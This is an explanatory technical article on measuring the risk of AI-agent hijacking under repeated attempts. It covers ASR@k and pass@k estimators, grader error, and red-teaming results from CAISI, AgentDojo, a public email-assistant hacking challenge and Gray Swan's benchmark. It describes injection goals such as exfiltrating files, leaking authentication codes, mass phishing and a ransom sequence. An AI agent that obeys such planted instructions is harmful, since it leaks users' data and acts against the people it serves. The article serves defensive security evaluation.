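# Estimating the risk that an AI agent is compromised when attackers can retry

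## Why one attempt is not enough to measure the risk

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, such as an email account, a web browser or a command line, so that it can carry out tasks with several steps. The model reads the user's request, calls a tool, reads the result, and keeps going until the task is done. Much of the text it reads, including incoming mail, web pages and shared files, comes from strangers. This text arrives in the same stream as the user's instructions, and the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data.

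In agent hijacking, an attacker writes instructions into an email, file or web page that the agent is likely to open, and the agent follows them as though they came from its user. It might forward private documents, or download and run a malicious program. Much of the research literature calls this indirect prompt injection. In a direct attack, the attacker is the user and types the hostile text into the prompt. A familiar example is a jailbreak, which tries to get a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. A direct attacker can retry at will, while a hijacker has to wait for somebody's agent to open the planted text and follow it.

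Testers commonly run each attack once and report the attack success rate, the share of attacks that worked. But someone deploying an agent usually needs to know how likely an attacker is to succeed at least once in the tries that time and money allow, which can be many. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, helped to analyse a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. At least one attempt succeeded against every model, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

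### Why the same input can give different outcomes

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token, which should make the output repeatable.

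In practice, a model can give different answers to the same request. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes this mainly to server load. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so the order affects the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, but subtracting 10^20 from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. The rounding differences inside a model are usually far smaller, but they can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. The same request may therefore get one answer at a busy hour and another at a quiet one, and users cannot see the load that causes the difference.

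Agents have further sources of variation. A search may return different results, a page may load too slowly, or new mail may arrive between runs. Everything the model reads or writes also becomes part of what it reads afterwards, so small differences grow. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software faults to repair. Runs of the same agent on the same fault often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies. Even at temperature 0, one agent's success rate ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% across ten identical evaluations.

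*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) isolated the variation that comes from the model alone by simulating ten tools that always return the same output for the same input. Six models each worked through 19 everyday tasks, such as scheduling a meeting or looking up a contact, ten times per task at temperature 1. The agents mostly called the same tools in the same order, with an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale where 1 means identical. The arguments, the details they passed to each tool, varied more, with an overlap of 0.69. Yagubyan found this variation mostly harmless for ordinary work, but an attacker may need only one argument to come out a certain way. For example, changing only the recipient's address can turn a routine email into a leak. Neither of these experiments involved an attack, so they measure only how much agents vary when nobody is trying to mislead them.

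### From one attempt to many

An attempt is one run of the agent against one attack input, ending in success or failure for the attacker. A scenario is one fixed combination of agent, legitimate job and attacker goal. For example, a user asks an assistant built on a particular model to summarize the day's appointments, and the attacker wants the assistant to email out a security code. The chance that a single attempt succeeds in a given scenario is p.

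A program, another model or a person must judge whether each attempt succeeded, and any mistakes in that judgment affect the measured p. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) treat a jailbreak attempt as one random draw from a process in which an attacker produces a prompt, the model answers it, and a judge returns 1 or 0. Each step can involve chance, and p reflects the combined effect of all three.

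Now let the attacker try k times. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p. Suppose that p stays the same throughout and that the attempts are independent, so the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. Then the chance that all k fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. In every other case at least one attempt succeeds:

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) give the example of an attack with a 1% chance of success on each attempt. Over 90 attempts, the chance that it succeeds at least once is about 60%, even though the chance on each attempt stays the same.

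| p | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | Expected attempts to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.99% | 100 |
| 10% | 10% | 65.1% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 10 |

While k times p is small, the risk is close to that product, so ten attempts carry nearly ten times the risk of one. As k increases further, the risk grows more slowly because it cannot exceed 100%. The table also shows that an agent with a p of 0.1% is about as likely to be compromised after 1,000 attempts as an agent with a p of 1% is after 100. Cutting p tenfold therefore means that the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success, which may be enough protection if something else stops them first but helps little otherwise.

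The last column gives E, the expected number of attempts until one succeeds. The attacker always makes one attempt, and with probability 1 − p it fails, leaving E more expected attempts. So E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p. People easily misread this average as a threshold below which they are safe. With a p of 1%, the average is 100 attempts, but the attacker has an even chance of success by the 69th. To be 95% sure of success, the attacker has to plan for 299.

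A test normally covers many scenarios, each with its own probability p that a single attack attempt succeeds. The attack success rate at k, or ASR@k, is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k across the scenarios, so ASR@1 is the average of p. Coding researchers call the same quantity pass@k, where success is the desired outcome. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, one agent repaired 34.4% of the faults on the first attempt (pass@1) and 52.9% when it had five attempts (pass@5).

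Published attack success rates often differ in what they count, including the number of attempts, k. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, draw an analogy with medicine, where nobody would call a new treatment better because its two-year survival rate was higher than the old treatment's three-year rate. Comparing a single-attempt rate with a best-of-many rate is the same mistake. If one agent has an ASR@1 of 5% and another has an ASR@100 of 20%, we can't tell from those figures which is safer. The paper recommends that testers write down the threat model before measuring, stating what counts as success, which attacker goals to sample, and what resources the attacker has. Testers must also state how they combine single outcomes into a rate.

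### What counts as a retry

The word "retry" covers at least four different things, and they differ in who decides how large k gets.

The simplest way to retry is to send the same input again. Nguyen and colleagues did this with 50 harmful requests in their original wording, sending each one 100 times to Llama 2-7B-Chat, a small model that is now very old. In their main benchmark, with a single response per request, none of the 50 had succeeded. With 100 responses each, half of the requests drew at least one that a model-based grader scored as harmful. That figure depended heavily on the grader. A keyword check, which counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, put it at 100%, and an informal reading by hand put it at about 42%. Repetition multiplies a grader's false alarms as well as real successes. If a grader wrongly counts 1% of harmless replies as successes, 100 harmless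 replies will yield at least one false success 63% of the time, as in the table's middle row.

In a direct attack like that one, the attacker chooses k, up to whatever limit cost or the provider sets. Hijackers have less control over k. They can send the same email twenty times, but a poisoned file in a shared folder gets another attempt only when the victim's agent opens it again, so in that case k depends on the victim's habits.

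An attacker can also have a program write a new variant for every attempt, for example with scrambled letters or odd capitals. If the program itself never changes, p is the average success rate over all the variants it might write, and the formula still holds. The result differs from that of rerunning a single variant. If half of the program's variants work 20% of the time and the other half never work, the average p is 10%, so ten new variants have a 65% chance of at least one success. An attacker who picks one variant at random and runs it ten times has only a 45% chance, because half of the variants never work. With new variants the attacker again controls k, provided they can deliver each one, which for a hijacker means another email or page every time.

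An attacker can also work through a pool of different techniques. If technique i succeeds with probability pᵢ and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of k techniques succeeds is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ). *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test environment for agent hijacking, sometimes scores a collection of attacks this way, counting a scenario as lost if any attack in the collection works. Taking the most effective of four phrasings for each scenario raised the success rate by another 10% over the best single phrasing. The attacker decides how many techniques from the pool to use, but after trying them all must repeat one or think of something new.

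Some test reports give a success rate per attack for such a series instead of an ASR@k. When Anthropic tested the browser extension for its Claude models, the attacker tried and combined known techniques, with 100 attempts per environment. Anthropic reported successes as a percentage of the attacks each model encountered. The chance that at least one of the 100 attempts succeeds could be far higher.

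Finally, one planted input can reach many users' agents. The attacker only has to write a single web page, and k is the number of agents that read it. The attacker can raise k by choosing a popular site, and individual users can't control it. If p is 0.1% and 10,000 agents visit, the attacker can expect about ten compromised agents and is almost certain of at least one. A user whose agent visits once still faces a risk of 0.1%, because k is 1 for that user, but the company that supplies all 10,000 agents faces the near-certainty of at least one compromise. Evaluators therefore have to state whose risk they are estimating. Using a single p is also only an approximation here, because the visiting agents are doing different tasks.

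### CAISI's 25 attempts

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, was an early demonstration of how repeated attempts affect the results of a hijacking test. CAISI used AgentDojo, whose design many later tests borrow from.

AgentDojo simulates four settings with 74 tools in total: an office workspace (email, calendar and files), the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote 97 user tasks, which are the legitimate jobs, and 27 injection tasks, which are the attacker's goals. They paired every user task with every injection task in the same setting. The workspace has 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks, which gives 240 pairs. Slack has 105 pairs, travel 140 and banking 144, for a total of 629. Each pair, combined with a specific agent under test, is a scenario.

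In a run, the attacker's text sits somewhere the agent will look while doing the user's job, such as the body of an email. Afterwards, a short program checks the state of the simulated setting to see whether the attacker's goal was met, for instance whether money has left the account. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the grader because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the grader. The standard score is the share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeds, with one attempt at each.

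CAISI repaired some faults in this framework, added injection tasks of its own, and ran the tests on agents powered by the version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024. At the time it was among the models that best resisted hijacking in AgentDojo. For the experiment with repeated attempts, CAISI chose five injection tasks of very unequal gravity:

- sending a harmless email to an untrusted recipient
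- downloading and running a malicious script
- sending a two-factor authentication code to an untrusted recipient
- finding everyone the user is meeting that day and sending each of them a personalized phishing email
- emailing out the five largest files in the user's cloud drive, deleting the originals and the sent message, and then sending the user a ransom demand

On single attempts, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average (ASR@1), though the rate was well above that for some of the five tasks and well below it for others. When CAISI attempted each attack 25 times, the average success rate (ASR@25) rose to 80%.

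Both numbers come from only five tasks and a model that is now more than two years old. Developers have worked on this weakness since. Anthropic, for example, described its much later Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model at the time on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection. The success rate against the old model could also exceed 80%, because the attacks did not change in response to failure, and CAISI separately showed that attacks written specially for this model did far better than stock ones. The experiment still shows that an average from single attempts can understate the risk by a wide margin, even when that average is already high.

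The formula does not match these results. With p = 57% and k = 25, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.43^25, or less than one in a billion, so the predicted success rate is almost 100%. The measured rate after 25 attempts was only 80%, which the formula predicts the attacker would pass by the second attempt. A single p that yields 80% after 25 attempts would have to be about 6%, far below the 57% that CAISI measured.

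The same discrepancy appears outside the five hijacking tasks. The coding agent that repaired 34.4% of faults at the first attempt should, by the same arithmetic, have repaired 88% within five attempts, but it repaired only 52.9%. The algebra is correct, so one of the assumptions behind it must fail when a test averages over several scenarios.

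## Estimating success within k attempts from test data

The formula fails on CAISI's results because it assumes a single scenario with a fixed p, whereas the 57% was an average over five tasks with very different success rates. To avoid this, testers can estimate the chance of success within k attempts separately for each scenario and then average the estimates. Even within a single scenario, testers don't know p and have only a record of n attempts, of which c succeeded.

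The most direct method is to make exactly k attempts in each scenario and record whether any of them worked. This is right on average but wasteful, because ten attempts give a single yes or no, and another ten could easily give the opposite. Most later work uses an estimator from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They tested Codex, an early OpenAI model that wrote short Python functions, on 164 programming problems. For each problem they generated 200 answers and checked them with automatic tests, which let them estimate pass@k for any k up to 100 from the same answers.

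### Counting subsets of the recorded attempts

Suppose a tester runs an attack 20 times and it works once. To estimate how likely an attacker is to succeed within ten attempts, the tester can pick ten of the 20 recorded attempts at random and treat them as the attacker's. The attacker succeeds if those ten include the one that worked. Ten is half of 20, so the estimated chance of success is 50%.

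In general, there are C(n, k) ways to choose k attempts from a record of n, and C(n − c, k) of them contain only failures. The estimate is the share of subsets that contain at least one success:

estimated chance of success within k attempts = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

In the example, there are 184,756 ways to choose ten attempts, and 92,378 of them leave out the success. If the record has fewer than k failures, every set of k attempts contains a success, so the estimate is 100%. For k = 1, the formula reduces to c/n, the observed success rate.

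This estimator is unbiased, which means that its average over many repetitions of the whole test equals the true value. Any given subset of k attempts, such as the first k, consists of independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, so the chance that it contains a success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The estimate is the average of a score given to each subset, which is 1 if the subset contains a success and 0 if it doesn't. Each score therefore has expected value 1 − (1 − p)^k. The expected value of an average is the average of the expected values, even when the subsets overlap, so the estimate has the same expected value.

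Chen and colleagues prove the same thing by algebra. The number of successes c follows a binomial distribution, so the expected share of all-failure subsets is the sum, over c from 0 to n − k, of

[C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)] × C(n, c) × p^c × (1 − p)^(n−c)

The three binomial coefficients simplify to C(n − k, c). Taking (1 − p)^k outside the sum leaves the probabilities of each possible number of successes in n − k attempts, which add up to 1. The expected share of all-failure subsets is therefore (1 − p)^k.

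Computing the formula directly is risky, because C(200, 100) is about 9 × 10^58 and software can lose accuracy with such numbers. Most of the factors cancel, leaving a product of only c terms:

1 − (1 − k/(n − c + 1)) × (1 − k/(n − c + 2)) × … × (1 − k/n)

With one success in 20 attempts and k = 10, the product has only one term, 1 − 10/20, so the estimate is 50%. With two successes, the product is (1 − 10/19) × (1 − 10/20), or 0.237, and the estimate rises to 1 − 0.237, or 76.3%.

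The proof assumes that attempts are independent and that p is constant, so the test has to meet both conditions. Thinkingbox, a simulated office for testing agents, resets its databases and opens a separate tool session for each attempt. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), who built Thinkingbox, warn in *One Success Isn't Reliability* that pass@k becomes unreliable if traces of one attempt are visible in the next. The test also has to use the same temperature setting as the deployment. For one small version of Codex, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for succeeding on a single attempt and 0.8 was best for getting at least one success in 100 attempts, because varied answers are more likely to include a correct one. By the same reasoning, a setting that makes an agent look safer on one attempt could make it less safe over many.

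### Why the plug-in estimate is too low

The plug-in estimator replaces p in the formula with the observed rate c/n. With one success in 20, that gives 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%, instead of 50%. This is equivalent to drawing ten attempts from the record and putting each one back before drawing the next. The same failure can come up twice, so the draw covers fewer distinct attempts and is less likely to include the success.

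The plug-in estimate is too low on average because (1 − p)^k, the chance that all k attempts fail, is a convex function of p, which means it falls steeply at first and then flattens. If p is 5%, the chance that ten attempts all fail is 60%. When the rate observed in a test is 0%, the plug-in estimate of this chance is 100%, which is 40 points too high. When the observed rate is 10%, the estimate is 35%, which is only 25 points too low. Equal and opposite errors in the observed rate therefore don't cancel in the result. By Jensen's inequality, a general theorem about averages of convex functions, the plug-in overstates the chance of total failure on average, and so understates the attacker's chance of success.

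The table below lists every likely result of a 20-attempt test when p is 5%. The true chance of success within ten attempts is then 40.1%.

| Successes in 20 attempts | How often this happens | Subset estimate for k = 10 | Plug-in estimate for k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 37.7% | 50.0% | 40.1% |
| 2 | 18.9% | 76.3% | 65.1% |
| 3 | 6.0% | 89.5% | 80.3% |
| 4 or more | 1.6% | over 95% | over 89% |
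| Average over all tests | | 40.1% | 33.6% |

In the most common outcome, a single success, the plug-in estimate is exactly right and the subset estimate is ten points too high. That excess offsets the tests in which the attack never works and both estimates are zero. The plug-in also varies less from test to test, with a standard error of 28 points against 32, and its typical error for a single scenario is smaller. But averaging over many scenarios reduces the random variation and not the bias. If every scenario had a p of 5%, the average of the subset estimates would have the smaller mean squared error with seven or more scenarios.

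The bias also distorts comparisons because it shrinks as n grows, so a tester who makes more attempts will report a higher risk for the same agent. Chen and colleagues found that some bias remains even when n is more than five times k. The underestimate can be large when k is far above n. Feng and colleagues used the plug-in estimator as a baseline, estimating success within 1,000 attempts from 100 attempts on each of 159 harmful requests. Across twelve combinations of attack, model and grader, it never overestimated the risk, and it missed by 12 percentage points on average.

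The subset estimator can't be used in that case, because a record of 100 attempts contains no subsets of 1,000, and no other estimator is unbiased. A particular record of n attempts with c successes has probability p^c × (1 − p)^(n−c). The expected value of any estimate computed from the record is a weighted sum of such terms, so it is a polynomial in p of degree at most n. The target, 1 − (1 − p)^k, is a polynomial of degree k. Two polynomials of different degree can't agree for every p between 0 and 1, so when k exceeds n, every estimator is biased for some values of p. Estimating success beyond n attempts therefore requires an assumption about p that can't be derived from the record.

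When k equals n, the only subset is the entire record, so the estimate is either 0 or 100%. A tester who wants a useful estimate for a single scenario should therefore make n several times as large as k.

### How precise the estimate is

Overlap between subsets makes the variance less obvious than the average. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive it exactly. Choose two subsets of size k at random from the n recorded attempts, and let r be the number of attempts they share. Together they contain 2k − r different attempts, so both consist entirely of failures with probability (1 − p)^(2k−r). If the two had nothing in common, this would be (1 − p)^(2k). The difference is the covariance that the shared attempts cause. Weighting it by the probability of each overlap gives the variance:

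variance = sum over r from 1 to k of [C(k, r) × C(n − k, k − r) / C(n, k)] × [(1 − p)^(2k−r) − (1 − p)^(2k)]

For 20 attempts, k = 10 and a p of 5%, the square root of this variance is the standard error of 32 points given above. A single batch of ten attempts, scored yes or no, would have a standard error of 49 points. Averaging two separate batches of ten would lower that to 35 points, so averaging over all the subsets gives a slightly more precise estimate from the same 20 attempts. Because p is unknown, the tester has to use c/n in its place in the variance formula.

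With few successes, an exact confidence bound is more informative than a standard error. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which a result at least as low as the observed one would occur only 5% of the time, and the lower bound is the value at which a result at least as high would occur only 5% of the time. One success in 20 gives a lower bound of 0.26% and an upper bound of 21.6%. Because the chance of success within k attempts always rises with p, the bounds on p can be converted directly into bounds on that chance. For ten attempts, they are 2.5% and 91%, so twenty attempts in one scenario provide very little information about what ten attempts would achieve.

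### Averaging over scenarios

Averaging the per-scenario estimates gives an estimate of ASR@k. Applying the formula only once, to the success rate of all attempts pooled together, can give too high an estimate. This is how the impossible prediction of almost 100% for CAISI's experiment came about. In an example population from Milletarì and Kundu, three quarters of the tasks have a p of 20% and one quarter have a p of 80%, so the average p is 35%. Putting 35% into the formula predicts 88% success within five attempts. Calculated separately, the chances are 67% for the harder tasks and almost 100% for the easier ones, and their weighted average is 75%. The pooled prediction is higher because it uses the average p of 35% for every attempt, even though almost all the easier tasks have succeeded after a few attempts and those left are mostly harder ones.

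Pooling scenarios overstates ASR@k, whereas using the plug-in estimate within each scenario understates it. Both errors arise because 1 − (1 − p)^k is concave in p, but the first comes from real differences in p between scenarios and the second from random error in measuring p, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

Pooling also makes the result look far more precise than it is. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with success probabilities drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and ran each task 20 times. The average success rate was 48%. Treating the 400 runs as 400 independent pieces of evidence gives a standard error of 0.025. The correct figure is 0.073, almost three times as large. There are two sources of error, and they shrink at different rates. With M scenarios and n attempts at each, the variance of the average success rate is

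(variance of p across scenarios) / M + (average of p(1 − p)) / (nM)

More attempts reduce only the second term, which is run-to-run noise. The first term comes from sampling only M scenarios. In the simulation, run-to-run noise accounts for a standard error of only 0.020. Even if we knew all 20 success probabilities exactly, the standard error would still be about 0.071, because another 20 tasks might have been harder or easier. A standard error of 0.025 would be correct for 400 different tasks run once each.

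To calculate a standard error for ASR@k that includes both sources of error, a tester can calculate the subset estimate for each scenario, take the standard deviation of these estimates across scenarios, and divide it by the square root of M. When the total number of attempts is fixed, testing more scenarios leaves fewer attempts for each. Spreading 2,000 attempts over 2,000 scenarios gives the best estimate of ASR@1 but no unbiased estimate for any larger k. With 20 attempts at each of 100 scenarios, the tester can estimate ASR@k up to k = 20.

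The larger standard error applies when the scenarios represent a wider population, such as everything an assistant might do at work. Someone who cares only about these scenarios can leave out the first term. The calculation also assumes that the scenarios are drawn independently from that population. AgentDojo's 629 scenarios share only 27 attacker goals, and attacks with the same goal are likely to succeed or fail together, so the scenarios provide less information than 629 unrelated ones would. A tester can allow for this by grouping scenarios by goal when calculating the error.

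A related measure, pass^k, is the chance that all k attempts succeed. For a scenario with success probability p, it equals p^k, and its unbiased estimate is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of k-attempt subsets that contain only successes. This measure suits a defence, which has to hold every time. If success means that the agent resists the attack, and p is now the attacker's chance per attempt, pass^k is (1 − p)^k, which is 1 minus the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts.

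Li and colleagues measured pass^20 on ordinary office work, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, with 507 tasks and 20 attempts at each. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of attempts and completed 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model, completed 89.4% of the tasks at least once but only 10.9% every time. The pooled formula fails here too. For Claude Opus 5 it gives 0.665^20, or about 0.03%, instead of the measured 47.5%, because the model was almost perfectly reliable on some tasks and unreliable on others.

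### When every attempt fails

If none of the n attempts succeeds, the subset estimator returns 0 for every k it can handle, and the variance formula gives a standard error of 0. Milletarì and Kundu point out that neither zero establishes that p is zero. With n attempts, a tester can't distinguish an attack that never works from one with a p well below 1/n. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, treat this as a limit of resolution, where a tester can count the scenarios that fall into the lowest bin but can't tell where in the bin each one lies.

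An upper bound is still available. Setting the chance of n failures in a row, (1 − p)^n, to 5% and solving for p gives the exact 95% upper bound:

upper bound on p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n above about 30 this is close to 3/n. After 0 successes in 200 attempts, the bound is 1.5%. That sounds reassuring until the attacker has more attempts. Putting the bound into the formula for k attempts gives

upper bound on success within k attempts = 1 − 0.05^(k/n)

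With n = 200 and k = 1,000, the upper bound is 1 − 0.05^5, or more than 99.9999%, so 200 failures are compatible with near-certain compromise within 1,000 attempts. When k equals n, the bound is always 95%. To lower it to 5%, a tester needs about 58 failed attempts, with no successes, for every attempt the attacker can make, or about 58,400 for an attacker with 1,000 attempts.

Failed attacks in many scenarios give a tighter bound, but only on the average success rate across those scenarios. Suppose that 100 scenarios get 20 attempts each and all 2,000 fail. The average success rate within 20 attempts is then at most 3%, with 95% confidence. Pooling the attempts is safe here because differences between scenarios can only push the true average further below the bound. But each scenario alone has only 20 failures, so its own bound for 20 attempts is 95%. The 3% bound therefore doesn't apply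 to an attacker who knows which scenario is weak and targets it.

### Six thousand emails to one assistant

*What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a public challenge to hack Fiu, an email assistant that ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had access to a file of secrets. Fifteen lines of security instructions told Fiu never to reveal the file or run commands from emails. Irarrázaval posted its address on Hacker News and invited people to extract the secret. In three days, 1,600 senders wrote 4,000 emails, and none succeeded. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) reports a final count of 6,000 attempts without a leak.

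If these had been 6,000 identical and independent trials, the upper bound on p would be 0.05%. The chance of at least one success could then be as high as 4.9% within 100 attempts and 39% within 1,000. Even on the most favourable reading, the challenge results don't rule out a substantial risk from a persistent attacker.

The trials were neither identical nor independent. The emails ranged from fake compliance audits to a message from Fiu's future self, and one person sent 20 variations in four minutes. Because p differed between emails, the bound applies to the average p of the emails this crowd happened to write. The agent also changed during the test. After a few hundred attacks it began to skip emails as probable injection attempts, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Around the 500th email it wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a "coordinated security exercise",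 so later senders were attacking an agent that already expected attacks. An assistant that finds one hostile message among a normal day's mail has no such warning, and its p could be higher.

Counting people instead of emails is one way to allow for similar emails from the same person. With about 2,000 participants and no successes, the upper bound on the chance that another participant of the same kind would succeed is 0.15%, three times the bound per email. This bound still applies only to forum readers who mostly sent one-shot messages. Irarrázaval considers a patient attacker with 20 exchanges more dangerous than someone sending 20 variations at once. Willison thinks that developers' training against injection is making attacks much harder, but he still advises against deploying an agent where a successful injection could do irreversible damage. The data fit both views, because the challenge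 is good evidence that casual attacks on this agent rarely worked but has little bearing on attackers with more skill or patience.

### Errors by the grader

All of these formulas take the recorded successes and failures as correct. If the grader wrongly counts a fraction f of failed attempts as successes, and misses a fraction m of real successes, then the test measures

apparent p = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

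The subset estimator gives an unbiased estimate for this apparent p, so running more attempts makes the estimate more precise but does not correct the grader's errors. With a false-positive rate of 0.5%, an attack that can never work appears to succeed within 100 attempts 39% of the time. Missed successes make the estimate too low. If p is 1% and the grader misses half of the successes, the apparent p is again 0.5%, and a true success rate of 63% within 100 attempts appears to be 39%.

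The counts alone don't show whether an occasional success is real or a grading error. One of Chen and colleagues' example programming problems had a real success probability of 0.5%, and its record would look just like that of an impossible problem whose grader wrongly passes 0.5% of attempts. How much false positives raise ASR@k also depends on how they are distributed. If the grader always misjudges the same 0.5% of scenarios and is right about the rest, false positives add at most half a percentage point at any k. If the same number of errors is spread evenly over all scenarios, they can add 39 points at k = 100.

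Feng and colleagues scored the same attacks with two automatic graders. In one setting, the attacker randomly changed letters and capitals in harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,000 attempts at each request. One grader put the success rate at 97.6% and the other at 88.0%, which means the model withstood 2.4% of requests according to the first and 12.0% according to the second, a fivefold difference. A small disagreement about individual replies could produce this gap. It would be enough for the more lenient grader to count one extra reply in 600 as harmful, spread evenly over the requests that the stricter one considered safe. The same grader was more lenient in all six pairings of attack and model, by 0.7 to 9.6 percentage points. The figures don't show which grader was more accurate.

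A tester can look for false positives by reading the transcripts behind the recorded successes, starting with scenarios that have only one or two, where a single mistake matters most. The tester can also run the agent on the same jobs with harmless text in place of the attack, so that any success the grader reports is a false positive. The zero-success bound applies here too, so showing that false positives add no more than 5% at k = 100 takes about 5,800 of these runs with no reported success.

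Corrections to a grader can also make published results incomparable. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's tests, gives success rates within 1, 10 and 100 attempts on ART, a benchmark of attacks on agents. It notes that Anthropic and the security firm Gray Swan found and corrected grading errors in the benchmark, so the numbers may differ from those in earlier system cards. Older figures from Gray Swan's testing still circulate, such as the 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% for Claude Opus 4.5 in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. These predate the correction, so comparing them with later models' results would mix changes in the agents with changes in the grading.

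## How differences between scenarios shape the curve

ASR@k averages over scenarios with very different values of p, and this average rises with k more slowly than the formula for a single scenario suggests. The mixing distribution describes how p varies across scenarios: what share of them have a p close to zero, what share lie around 10%, and so on. If f(p) is its density, then

ASR@k = average of 1 − (1 − p)^k = 1 − ∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp, with p running from 0 to 1

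For a test with a finite list of scenarios, the integral is just the average of (1 − p)^k over the list.

Two attempts are enough to show what the spread does. Both fail with probability (1 − p)², and the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance. If m is the average p, then

ASR@2 = 1 − (1 − m)² − variance of p

Putting the average p into the simple formula therefore overstates ASR@2 by exactly the variance of p. For larger k there is no such tidy expression, but the error has the same direction. Because (1 − p)^k is convex in p, its average is at least (1 − m)^k, and the two are equal only if every scenario has the same p. Moving the values of p further apart, with the average unchanged, lowers ASR@k again. The lowest possible value is m itself, which occurs when every p is either 0 or 1, so that retrying never helps. This gives limits that hold for any mixing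 distribution:

m ≤ ASR@k ≤ 1 − (1 − m)^k

When p averages 10% across scenarios, ASR@10 can be anywhere from 10% to 65%, depending on how much p varies between them. A tester who knows only the average can't narrow that range.

CAISI's hijacking result, 57% on single attempts and 80% within 25, falls between these limits and gives some information about how p varied between scenarios. When p is 20%, an attack fails 25 times in a row only 0.4% of the time. The 20% failure rate after 25 attempts must therefore have come almost entirely from scenarios with a p below 20%, and these must have made up about a fifth of the test or more. For example, the averages would be 57% and 80% if the attack had a p of 71% in four of the five tasks and never worked in the fifth, though many other arrangements would also fit.

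The plug-in estimator tends to underestimate the risk, whereas the simple formula overestimates it, so on average the true value lies between their results. Both errors were large when Feng and colleagues attacked GPT-4.1-mini with ADV-LLM, a language model trained to write hostile endings for harmful requests. They measured an ASR@1,000 of 75.2%, while the plug-in estimate from 100 attempts per request was 63.4%. The simple formula would have given at least 99.6%, because an ASR@200 of 66.9% requires an average p of at least 0.55%.

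### Claude Opus 4.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark

Anthropic's November 2025 announcement of Claude Opus 4.5 included a chart of attack success rates on Gray Swan's ART benchmark. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, transcribed the figures for five models, all in their "thinking" versions. The table compares them with the simple formula's predictions, which are based on each model's single-attempt rate.

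| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts, measured | 10 attempts, formula | 100 attempts, measured | 100 attempts, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 74.0% | 87.8% | over 99.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 73.7% | 92.0% | over 99.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 51.1% | 58.0% | 85.6% | over 99.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 41.9% | 53.1% | 72.4% | over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 38.2% | 63.0% | 99.2% |

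The formula's estimates are too high for every model. For Opus 4.5, the estimate is too high by less than five percentage points at ten attempts and by 36 points at 100. A shared p would have to be 4.0% to produce the measured 33.6% at ten attempts, but 1.0% to produce the measured 63.0% at 100. Between the tenth and the hundredth attempt, attacks succeeded in 44% of the cases that had resisted the first ten, which corresponds to a p of only 0.65%. The easy cases were compromised early, so the later attempts were mostly against hard ones.

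It isn't entirely clear what counts as an attempt here. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model, Gray Swan drew the attacks from a public contest in which expert testers refined their strategies against leading models, and picked a subset that had worked on several of them. So 4.7% is the success rate of proven attacks, not of attacks in general. Anthropic doesn't specify whether ten attempts means one attack run ten times or ten different attacks. Willison takes it to mean ten different ones. The card also has separate charts for indirect attacks and for a wider set that includes direct injection and jailbreaks, and the title of the launch chart, "Susceptibility to prompt-injection style attacks", could describe either.

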